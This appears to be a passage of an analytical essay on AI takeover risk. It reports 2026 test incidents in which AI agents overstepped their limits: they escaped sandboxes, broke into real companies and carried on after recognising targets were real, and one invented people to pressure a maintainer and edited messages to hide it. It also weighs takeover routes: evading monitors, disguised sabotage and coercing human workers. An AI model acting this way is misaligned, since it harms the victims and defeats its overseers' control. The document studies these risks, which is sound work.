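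A decision to withdraw an AI system's access may also take time to carry out. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ ошибся в войне с Ираном?* reports that President Trump barred government agencies from using Anthropic's technology just before the war with Iran, yet the armed forces used Claude in the opening strikes. If that timing is right, even a presidential order did not immediately remove a system that was doing nothing to resist. Companies also have competitive reasons to hesitate before withdrawing access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

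Delegation may also be slower than the figures from AI companies suggest. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to agents. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used it, but adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. That gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people will have time to adapt.

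The extra time helps only if people use it to build safeguards, and those can be slow to arrive too. The Pentagon made Maven central to its operations within about a year, while the replacement for its 1980s target database was years behind schedule. Slow adoption by dentists and law firms would not help much if AI laboratories and armies, where a rogue AI could do the most harm, adopted AI first. Slow adoption in ordinary businesses would help more against gradual disempowerment, which requires AI to replace people almost everywhere, but would only delay it unless the competitive pressure behind it also eased.

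Companies also have a financial reason to be careful, because an AI that steals or destroys things loses its owner money and customers. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the first risk listed in Anthropic's filing is that its models have taken "harmful actions that no user or third party directed". That gives investors a reason to demand better controls.

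This should work well against clumsy AIs whose owners pay for the damage. But Christiano's AIs would make money for their owners until it was too late, so there would be few losses to learn from. In gradual disempowerment, the companies might do very well while their former workers suffered. Armies are even less exposed to market pressure, and they may not measure the harm they do. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He said militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to protect civilians, so they don't get them.

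## Whether computer security would stop a capable AI

An AI that nobody has given a useful job or account would have to break in. During 2026, AI systems that their developers were testing broke into real companies several times, so ordinary computer security won't keep a capable AI out everywhere. It is much less clear whether an AI could keep control of the machines it broke into after their owners found out, and most takeover scenarios require both.

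### What an intruder has to get past

Like the intruder in the hospital, an AI would need to get into the network and move through it without setting off an alarm. If it did set one off, it would also have to deal with people trying to remove it.

Human attackers often fail because they lack skill or time. Few people can find a zero-day in well-made software, and those who can have to choose their targets. They get tired and make mistakes, or give up when a week's work leads nowhere. Skilled attackers have left many badly defended organisations alone because they had better targets.

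AI removes much of this protection. If one copy of a model can find zero-days, so can every other copy. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an AI that scanned about 9,000 possible targets before it broke into one. Another AI needed a phone number to get an email account, and it kept trying different ways to obtain the number after most people would have given up.

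Other obstacles don't depend on the attacker's skill or patience. An AI can't log in to an air-gapped machine without help from a person, and it can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. Working fast also leaves more traces. A thousand copies guessing passwords produce a thousand times as many failed logins as one, so the attack is easier to notice if someone is monitoring logins.

### How well AI systems attack simulated networks

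The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built two simulated networks to measure hacking ability. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across the 10. No earlier model had completed them all, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

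Mythos Preview failed on the other network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

A 30% success rate is high for an attacker who can keep trying. If nobody noticed the failures, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. AISI's networks had no active defenders to notice them, and the AI faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

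AISI also has a larger set of separate tasks that test single skills, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task AI could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, that is the difference between nearly tripling and growing almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of the longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, so these tasks can no longer measure its limit. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI timed human experts on only a few of them, but the developers of both models have built stronger ones since.

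Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in a very wide range of software without human help. It therefore gave the model a limited release, called Project Glasswing, so that selected companies could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. The Decoder reports that these partners also received the stronger version. The release tested in practice the idea that defenders should get the best bug finders first. But the repairs protect only people who install them, and the defenders' lead lasts only until somebody else has a similar model. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

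### Real break-ins during testing

The most serious known case happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model inside a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The AI agents could fetch software packages through one internal program, so the sandbox wasn't air-gapped. On 8 July they used a zero-day vulnerability in that program to reach the internet.

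The agents guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into its systems using exposed passwords and other flaws. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level control of a group of machines, and downloaded four private code collections. Hugging Face's logs recorded more than 17,000 events, but the agents did not tamper with any public models or data, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

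OpenAI had received several warnings. In May, its agents began using the package program to leave notes for one another, and an internal team saw some of this. In late June, agents took control of the program itself. A monitoring tool raised the alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Then the agents' activity crashed the program, and OpenAI took it offline on 5 July. The company removed the shared password, blocked the flaws it knew about, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents got onto the internet through a different flaw on 8 July.

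Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and worked out the next day that its own agents were probably responsible. It has since said it could have reacted sooner, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

The news led Anthropic to search the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs, and it found three break-ins. In August it found a fourth, which the first search had missed. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes the fourth break-in in the most detail.

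| AI system | What it did | How it behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Gained administrator access to another organisation's machine and viewed one person's data | Tried eight times to abandon the task first, but had no way to exit |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took passwords and user data from a real company with a name like its fictional target's, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
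| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

In all four cases, Anthropic had told the AI that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The first three cases Anthropic found involved only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Some of these break-ins dated from April, but the two companies Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything. The site hosting the malicious package did remove it automatically after about an hour, but by then the package had already given Mythos 5 the security company's passwords.

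AISI had a separate incident in July, during a test it had deliberately connected to the internet. It ran one exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an AI acted against real people or organisations. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports 19 actions in total, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs.

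Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that in another OpenAI case, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website after a setup mistake like Anthropic's.

These incidents are easy to overinterpret. The testers had told the AIs to hack something and had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The AIs mostly attacked whatever was easy to reach, so their success shows that many systems on the internet are poorly defended, which security professionals already knew. Ross McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that whether an attack succeeds still depends on the same security basics as it has for thirty years. His argument fits the break-ins that relied on weak passwords, but it fits the OpenAI case less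 well, because OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in the program that was meant to contain them.

In other ways the incidents may understate the danger. In the four cases Anthropic disclosed, its models did not try to hide what they had done. The agent in AISI's worst case did try, by editing its earlier messages after someone publicly pointed out what it was doing, but it too seems to have been pursuing only its exercise. An AI trying to gain power would have more reason to hide its actions. Investigators can also count only the break-ins they find. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, which is some reassurance about its own models. But when Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, looked into OpenAI agents that had probed government websites, they found that some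 records were missing and could not rule out access to sensitive data.

Anthropic at first blamed the test setup more than the models, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It then replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that it might be doing harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls this biased reasoning and recklessness.

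### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Online banking relies on it, and phones use it to check that updates come from the manufacturer. Unlike an ordinary flaw in one program, a weakness in a widely used cryptographic method affects every system that relies on it, so several layers of defence that looked independent could fail together.

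On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting code won't fix them, and systems that use the affected cryptography will have to replace it. Both companies told the US government before the public and are keeping their methods secret.

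The statement says there is no immediate threat to the public, but it leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the danger. It does not name the affected methods or say how much computing power an attack would take or whether it would need a quantum computer. Such a machine could solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary computer, but nobody has yet built one on the necessary scale.

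Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which learned of the discovery through classified channels, supports that assessment. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerns methods now in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. So there is no reason to think that an AI can now read everyone's messages. But attacks on cryptography tend to get easier as researchers improve them, and AI could speed up that work.

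Keeping an attack method secret protects the public from outside attackers, but it gives much less protection against takeover by the models that discovered it or by a similar model elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI say that they have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop the models from developing such attacks. The success of these measures depends on the same kinds of controls that failed in July.

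The announcement is easily confused with research Anthropic published five days earlier. That research describes a theoretical attack on two of the newer standards meant to replace today's methods, but the attack would need an absurdly large quantum computer. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports an IBM cryptographer's statement that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would fall well short. The replacements therefore still look sound, though Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in their mathematics over the long run.

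### How long a known fix takes to arrive

The replacements are called post-quantum standards because they were designed to resist quantum computers. They use different mathematics, so the weaknesses announced in December do not affect them. NIST, the US standards agency, published the first ones in 2024, so the fix was available before anyone announced the problem. That is close to the best case for defenders, but most organisations will still need years to install the fix.

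Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended. The US government brought its deadline for federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030. Britain wants its highest-priority systems switched by the end of 2030 and everything else by 2035, and the NCSC did not change those dates after the discovery.

Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and people whose devices update themselves will get it without doing anything. Organisations have a harder job. They have to find every place where they use cryptography, including door passes, wi-fi and software signatures, then issue new digital certificates and sign their software again. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that some equipment has its means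 of checking updates built permanently into the hardware, so the owner has to replace the whole device. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) advises owners to isolate and monitor anything they can't upgrade.

Delay also causes damage that a later fix can't undo. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they know how to decrypt it.

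Ordinary patches arrive much faster than this, but the last few machines are always a problem. Suppose a hospital group has 5,000 computers with the same flaw, and each week its staff update half of those that remain. After ten weeks the number still exposed is

5,000 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 5

A human attacker might never find those five, but an AI could check all 5,000 in an afternoon. It might have learned about the flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch.

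AI's hacking ability is improving faster than defenders can replace their equipment, which is a serious problem for them. If the length of hacking task that AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about a thousandfold between now and Britain's 2030 deadline. AISI warns that its trend is not a forecast, and the true figure could be far lower. But even if AI improved much more slowly, it could still change a great deal before a water company replaces its equipment. This is why security officials now emphasise the ability to switch cryptographic methods quickly. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes that ability as the real measure of readiness.

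### What defenders gain from AI

Developers can use AI to look for flaws before they release a program, which is the main reason Buterin expects computer security to favour defenders in the long run. How well this works depends on whether attackers' AI finds the same flaws as the developers' AI. Suppose a program has 200 flaws and the developer's AI finds 95% of them, leaving 10. An attacker who uses the same model in the same way may find none of those 10. But suppose the attacker has a different or newer model, with just a 10% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is then

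1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or about 65%

If the developer had found all but one of the flaws, the attacker's chance would be only 10%. Finding the last few flaws therefore matters far more than finding the same number earlier, and a developer who stops after finding 95% of the flaws gains little protection against a determined attacker.

Formal verification offers more certainty than searching for flaws, because a proof covers every possible input, while a search can miss some flaws. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel (the core program that controls what a computer's other programs may do). Its developers verified its code, and it withstood an attack by a team working for DARPA, the US military's research agency.

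The proof assumes that the processor works as described, so a fault or a hidden trapdoor in the chip could defeat it. It also doesn't cover the programs that run on top of the kernel. A payment program running on seL4 would still pay a thief who had the right password. The specification itself could be wrong, and people have to check that for themselves. Size is another limit, since seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of code and the operating system on an ordinary laptop has tens of millions.

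AI is now good at writing long computer-checked proofs in mathematics, so verifying software should become much easier. That would also help with Demski's objection that misaligned AIs could do defensive work badly on purpose. People would not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a small independent program can check it. They would still have to read the specification carefully, since a dishonest AI could prove that the code meets a specification that sounds right but leaves a gap. But checking a few pages of specification is far easier than checking a million lines of code, and writing these proofs may be the most useful thing an untrusted AI could do for computer security.

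Better software doesn't protect equipment that never receives it. In November the NCSC warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that can uncover old weaknesses, and that AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure could come within two years. Organisations with the oldest equipment often have the least money to replace it. Chris Hickman, chief security officer of the security company Keyfactor, told Free Press Journal that critical infrastructure and organisations short of resources may struggle to move fast enough.

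People can also let an intruder in. The maintainer in AISI's test did the right thing, but an AI could write to a thousand maintainers as easily as to one. If 1% of them accepted its code, it would get into ten projects, some of which might be part of software that thousands of companies use. Requiring a second person to approve every change would help a lot. If that person also had only a 1% chance of being fooled, and checked the code instead of trusting the first reviewer, the expected number of successes would fall from ten to 0.1.

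AI tools that help with reviewing can also be fooled. In AISI's test, one agent left instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and obey them. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins by its own models. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably. However, Anthropic ran this check after it knew what to look for, so the monitors might do worse against an attack nobody has seen before.

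### Breaking in and staying in

An owner who knows about an intruder has big advantages. The owner can disconnect machines, change every password, wipe the disks and restore everything from a clean backup. Defenders can also use AI for this work. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face ran a Chinese model on its own computers during its response to the hack.

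Removing an intruder completely is still difficult. Suppose an AI has hidden 40 ways back into a network, and the staff have a 95% chance of finding each one. Their chance of finding all 40 is about 13% (0.95⁴⁰). Rebuilding everything is safer, but it could take a hospital days or weeks, and it won't work if the backups are infected too.

An intruder can return even after a sensible response, as OpenAI found in early July. Its staff shut down the program that the agents had taken over and blocked the known flaws, but within three days agents had found another way through. OpenAI could have ended the problem by switching the agents off, but a company attacked by a rogue AI running on somebody else's computers could not do that and would have to keep the AI out again and again.

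Attacking thousands of organisations at once would make the response harder, because a limited number of experts can clean up a network. But it would also expose the attacker's zero-days. Once defenders have seen one in use, they can identify and fix it everywhere, and people install patches much faster when break-ins are widely reported. To keep control, the AI would have to find new flaws faster than the defenders could fix them, while the defenders used AI to look for the same flaws. METR's evaluators thought the agents of early 2026 could not have made a rogue deployment robust against that kind of search. The models that broke into companies later in the year were better at getting in, but none had to survive a long effort to remove it.

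An AI might not need to stay in the systems it broke into, however. Stolen money that it had moved elsewhere would still be useful after the victim had removed it, and so would a copy of its weights on a rented server. A cautious AI would probably rather run in a few hidden places than openly control thousands of networks, which is how Karnofsky's scenario begins. Open control would be more useful if the owners couldn't shut their machines down for long. A shop can close its website for a week while engineers rebuild it, but a power company can't turn off the grid for that long.

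## Whether control of computers gives control of the physical world

Suppose an AI could get into any computer connected to the internet and stay there. It could read almost everyone's email, steal money and bring most businesses to a halt. But it would have no soldiers, and it would need people or machines to move any physical object. Its power would depend on how much physical work is done by machines that computers control, and on whether people would keep doing the rest of that work.

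### What an AI would still lack

Weapons are the most obvious thing that an AI controlling only computers would lack. An army can keep its most dangerous weapons off outside networks and require people to take part in firing them. If it does, an AI that had broken into every office computer at the defence ministry could read the plans for a missile but couldn't launch one. It could still try to trick the people who can, for example by faking signs of an attack.

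Guards and fences protect things that somebody would have to carry away, such as nuclear material or samples of a dangerous virus. An AI can't carry these away itself, but it might be able to change the list of people allowed through the gate. A guard who only checks names on a screen offers no more protection than the computer that stores the list, while a guard who knows the staff by sight is harder to fool.

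Power stations and waterworks often have manual controls. If the operators realise that a computer is giving them false readings, they can disconnect it and work the valves and switches by hand. RAND, an American research organisation, has an exercise in which AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. Manual controls would help a lot if such an attack hit a few plants. If it hit every plant in a country on the same day, there might not be enough people who knew how to use them, especially if companies had cut staff after automating.

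Laboratory work needs skilled people as well as good instructions, and much of their skill comes from practice. An AI could get around this by paying a laboratory to do the work without revealing its purpose. The need for skilled people is therefore a much better barrier when they ask what the work is for.

### Stuxnet

Attackers have already used software to break machines inside an air-gapped plant. The United States and Israel developed hostile software called Stuxnet to slow down Iran's nuclear programme. It targeted the plant at Natanz, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges enriched uranium. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes how Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them shook to pieces. Meanwhile, the control room screens displayed normal readings from weeks earlier, and the managers blamed human error. An attack hidden in this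 way makes manual controls useless, because operators don't know they need them.

The software crossed the air gap because people carried it in. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes Ralph Langner, an expert on industrial security, who says the attackers infected the plant's contractors, whose security was much weaker than the plant's. He says the contractors then unknowingly brought the software in on their own devices and memory sticks. Popular Science's *Obama Ordered Stuxnet Virus, Part of Organized Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) reports instead that spies planted it. An AI could infect contractors in the same way without recruiting anyone.

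The operation took years and had the support of two governments. The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) reports that it began in 2006 under President Bush and that President Obama accelerated it. It became public in the summer of 2010. Aanonsen lists the US National Security Agency and Israel's Unit 8200 among the agencies involved, with the CIA in overall charge.

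The attackers also needed to know a great deal about the plant. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, explains that an attack like this has to work on three layers. The software spreads through ordinary computers, then manipulates the controllers that run the machinery, and then exploits a physical weakness in the machinery. At Natanz, the weakness was the fragile rotor that spins inside each centrifuge. Langner believes the attackers had to build a working copy of a group of centrifuges and run it with real uranium gas. A reader of Schneier's blog wondered if a supercomputer simulation would have been enough. Another replied that an accurate simulation needs detailed measurements of the real machine, and by then it may be easier to test on the machine itself.

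Experts disagree about how hard it would be to repeat an attack like Stuxnet. Langner thinks later attackers would not need the resources of a state, because the same methods would work on other targets and the attackers could skip disguising the damage as ordinary breakdowns. He estimates that this disguise took well over half the development cost. The political scientist Jon Lindsay concludes from Stuxnet's complexity that such attacks are harder than people assume and slightly increase the advantage strong states have over weak ones.

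An AI could write the code cheaply and might steal a plant's designs from its contractors' computers, which supports Langner's argument. But the saving he describes comes from leaving out the disguise, which only works for an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed. An AI that was still preparing a takeover would need to avoid notice, so it would have to build the disguise too.

The damage was also limited. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. This was more than they expected even for an unreliable model, and they thought Stuxnet might be the reason. Langner warns that the problems at Natanz could have had another cause. The plant survived, and Aanonsen notes that Israel and the United States attacked it again in 2025, this time openly.

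Stuxnet let its makers break centrifuges but not run the plant. An AI that wanted to rule would need to keep many machines working, which takes more knowledge and help than sabotage does. It could still use sabotage as a threat if it could cause enough at once. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen discusses, doubts that attackers can manage this. He argues that making a cyberattack faster, more damaging or easier to control tends to make it worse in the other two respects. Jason Healey replies that one attack can hit many systems, and that states have caused little damage so far because they haven't been willing to take bigger risks. His reply applies well to an AI attempting takeover, which would already be risking everything. But the AI would still have to study each kind of plant it wanted to damage, or find equipment that many plants share.

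### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led RAND's May 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

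RAND's researchers concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI could fire all 12,000 or so in the world. People are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three ways AI might start such a war. A government could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by any of these methods. *One does not simply replace the humans* adds that a nuclear war would destroy the AI's surroundings as well as ours.

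Disease was a more serious possibility. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them after the people who maintained its computers had died. Defences like the air filters and rapid tests that Buterin proposes would also make the earlier steps harder. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

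The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable, whereas people could survive ordinary global warming by moving towards the poles. The study called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear what AI would contribute. Lee's objection to a secret arms factory seems even stronger here, because the chemical plants would have to be enormous and stay hidden for a long time.

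An AI could also combine methods. According to the study, a disease would not need to be as deadly if nuclear weapons then hit the places where people had survived.

Vermeer concludes that each scenario would be "immensely challenging" for an AI and could not happen by accident, but that extinction is not out of the question. An AI would need four things to bring it about:

- the objective of causing extinction
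- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missiles or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development over a very uncertain danger. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent gases, watch for pandemics and fund AI safety research.

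The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that people who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, which then surrendered. Once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked to decide what to do with everyone else. The Observatory also says that RAND examined only three methods and gave no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to those. It adds that two of the routes to nuclear war, deception and unauthorised control, are serious dangers whether or not anyone survives to rebuild.

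The objection about takeover is right. An AI that wanted to rule people would not need the objective of killing them all, and it would not have to manage without them. It would therefore need to meet only two of Vermeer's four requirements, controlling physical systems and deceiving people. AI has made more progress on those two than on managing without people.

Rotterdam is a less convincing example. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could have bombed other cities. An AI with no soldiers would have to make a credible threat, then find someone to enforce its orders after people gave in. The complaint about the three methods is also hard to assess, because the Observatory doesn't describe a fourth in any detail. A reader asked for a concrete counterexample. Like MIRI, the Observatory would say that nobody should expect to think of everything a superintelligence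 could. But RAND deliberately kept its study narrow, and it is still useful to know that three of the best-known methods would be so difficult.

### The workers behind the machines

Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, uses the point about maintenance to argue against sudden extinction. Yudkowsky had written that losing to a powerful AI could look like everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. Heninger replies that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died tomorrow, nobody would run the power stations or replace worn-out parts, and the AI would soon stop working too.

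An AI runs on chips that last about five to seven years, and making more of them requires a very long supply chain. According to Cotra, robots would have to dig very pure quartz out of specialised mines, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns using light. They would also have to construct buildings for the chips and new power sources to run them. All of this equipment has parts that wear out, and other factories make those parts from materials from other mines.

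Epoch AI's chip counts give an idea of the scale. If a chip lasts six years, an AI population has to replace a sixth of its hardware each year just to stay the same size. The world had about 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, so keeping them all in use would take

15 million ÷ 6 = 2.5 million new ones a year

That is about a quarter of what the world's factories added in 2025. A smaller population would need fewer, but a chip factory can't be scaled down to match, because making even one advanced chip requires nearly all of the same machines and suppliers.

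The AI would also need the kind of unwritten knowledge that Ball described at TSMC. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee discussed what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thought it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies could train AI on this knowledge beforehand, because automating chip production would be very profitable, or that the AI might be intelligent enough to work it out again by reading and by trial and error.

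Heninger accepts that an AI might learn all this, but doubts that it would risk its survival on skills it had never tested. Practising would be hard to hide, because people would notice an AI making its own chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals.

An AI that needed very little computing power might be able to do without the supply chain for a while. The grid would probably fail soon after people stopped running it, but solar panels can last for 30 years, and there would be plenty of abandoned chips. A few robots that could repair each other might slowly collect enough panels and chips to start rebuilding industry. This is plausible for a highly efficient AI with good robots and no enemies left. But the AI would have to be sure the plan would work before it killed anyone, and even a few thousand survivors could wreck its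 solar panels.

Readers of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, the same essay on another site (TAI means transformative AI), thought that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would have foreseen this problem and made itself independent first. One of them worried more about an AI that was capable enough to cause a disaster but too foolish to see that it would be a victim. It might seize data centres and power supplies, and then find that nobody was left to make repairs. The need for human workers would not protect against an AI like that, because it deters only AIs that plan ahead and care about surviving, as Heninger recognises.

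### Ruling while still dependent

An AI that needed human workers could still take over, because it could keep those workers. Human rulers have always depended on farmers and builders, and many have stayed in power for decades. A reader of Heninger's essay expected an AI's quickest route to independence to involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations. Cotra thinks AIs might control the world securely while still relying on people for important physical jobs. AIs could also become independent by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed, as they do in AI 2027.

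Heninger replies that an AI would have to get an enormous number of people in many countries to cooperate, which is much harder than persuading a chosen few. This is a good answer if the AI has to persuade them one by one. But power station workers already keep AI running in return for wages, mostly without thinking about it. If an AI gained control of their employers and kept paying the workers, it would not have to persuade them. Heninger's reply is stronger once the takeover is out in the open and the workers have a reason to stop.

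The number of workers AIs need therefore matters a lot. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She imagines the number falling to a thousand or so unskilled workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions. Lee thinks this arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people completely, but would take far more than a thousand workers. People have to climb telephone poles and squeeze into crawl spaces, and if the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He also doubts that people would put up with the arrangement.

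Cotra worries that if only hundreds or thousands of workers were essential, an AI could manage with a few people it had coerced and a few who had willingly changed sides. Tens of millions would be harder to watch and threaten. Even then, the AI might survive scattered resistance, even a good deal of it. If 1% of 30 million workers, or 300,000 people, walked out, most workplaces would lose only one worker in a hundred. A walkout of the same size could stop chip production altogether if it included the staff of a few key companies. Heninger points out that each stage of the chip supply chain has only a few such companies, so the AI would depend most on people who are fairly few and easy to find. These people would be the best placed to stop the AI, but also the most obvious ones for it to bribe or threaten.

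### Robots in 2026

Robots would end the dependence if they could do all of this work, but in 2026 they were a long way from doing so. In her debate with Lee, Cotra put production of humanoid robots at thousands or tens of thousands and said they weren't very useful yet.

She suspects the main problem is robots' brains. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more capable, and she cites a recent Google DeepMind advance in which robots coped with small changes in their surroundings. Lee thinks their bodies are a problem too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Doing this is much harder for a robot than dancing. A person can also work for decades, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

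Lee is cautious because robots that already work have spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship delivered lunch, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects maintenance costs and low profits are the reason, since the technology needed no great breakthrough.

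Simple arithmetic helps explain the disagreement. The table shows how long the total number of useful humanoid robots would take to reach various levels if factories built 10,000 in the first year.

| Robots needed | If production doubles every year | If production doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7 years | 4 years |
| 10 million | 10 years | 6 years |
| 100 million | 13 years | 7 years |
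| 1 billion | 17 years | 9 years |

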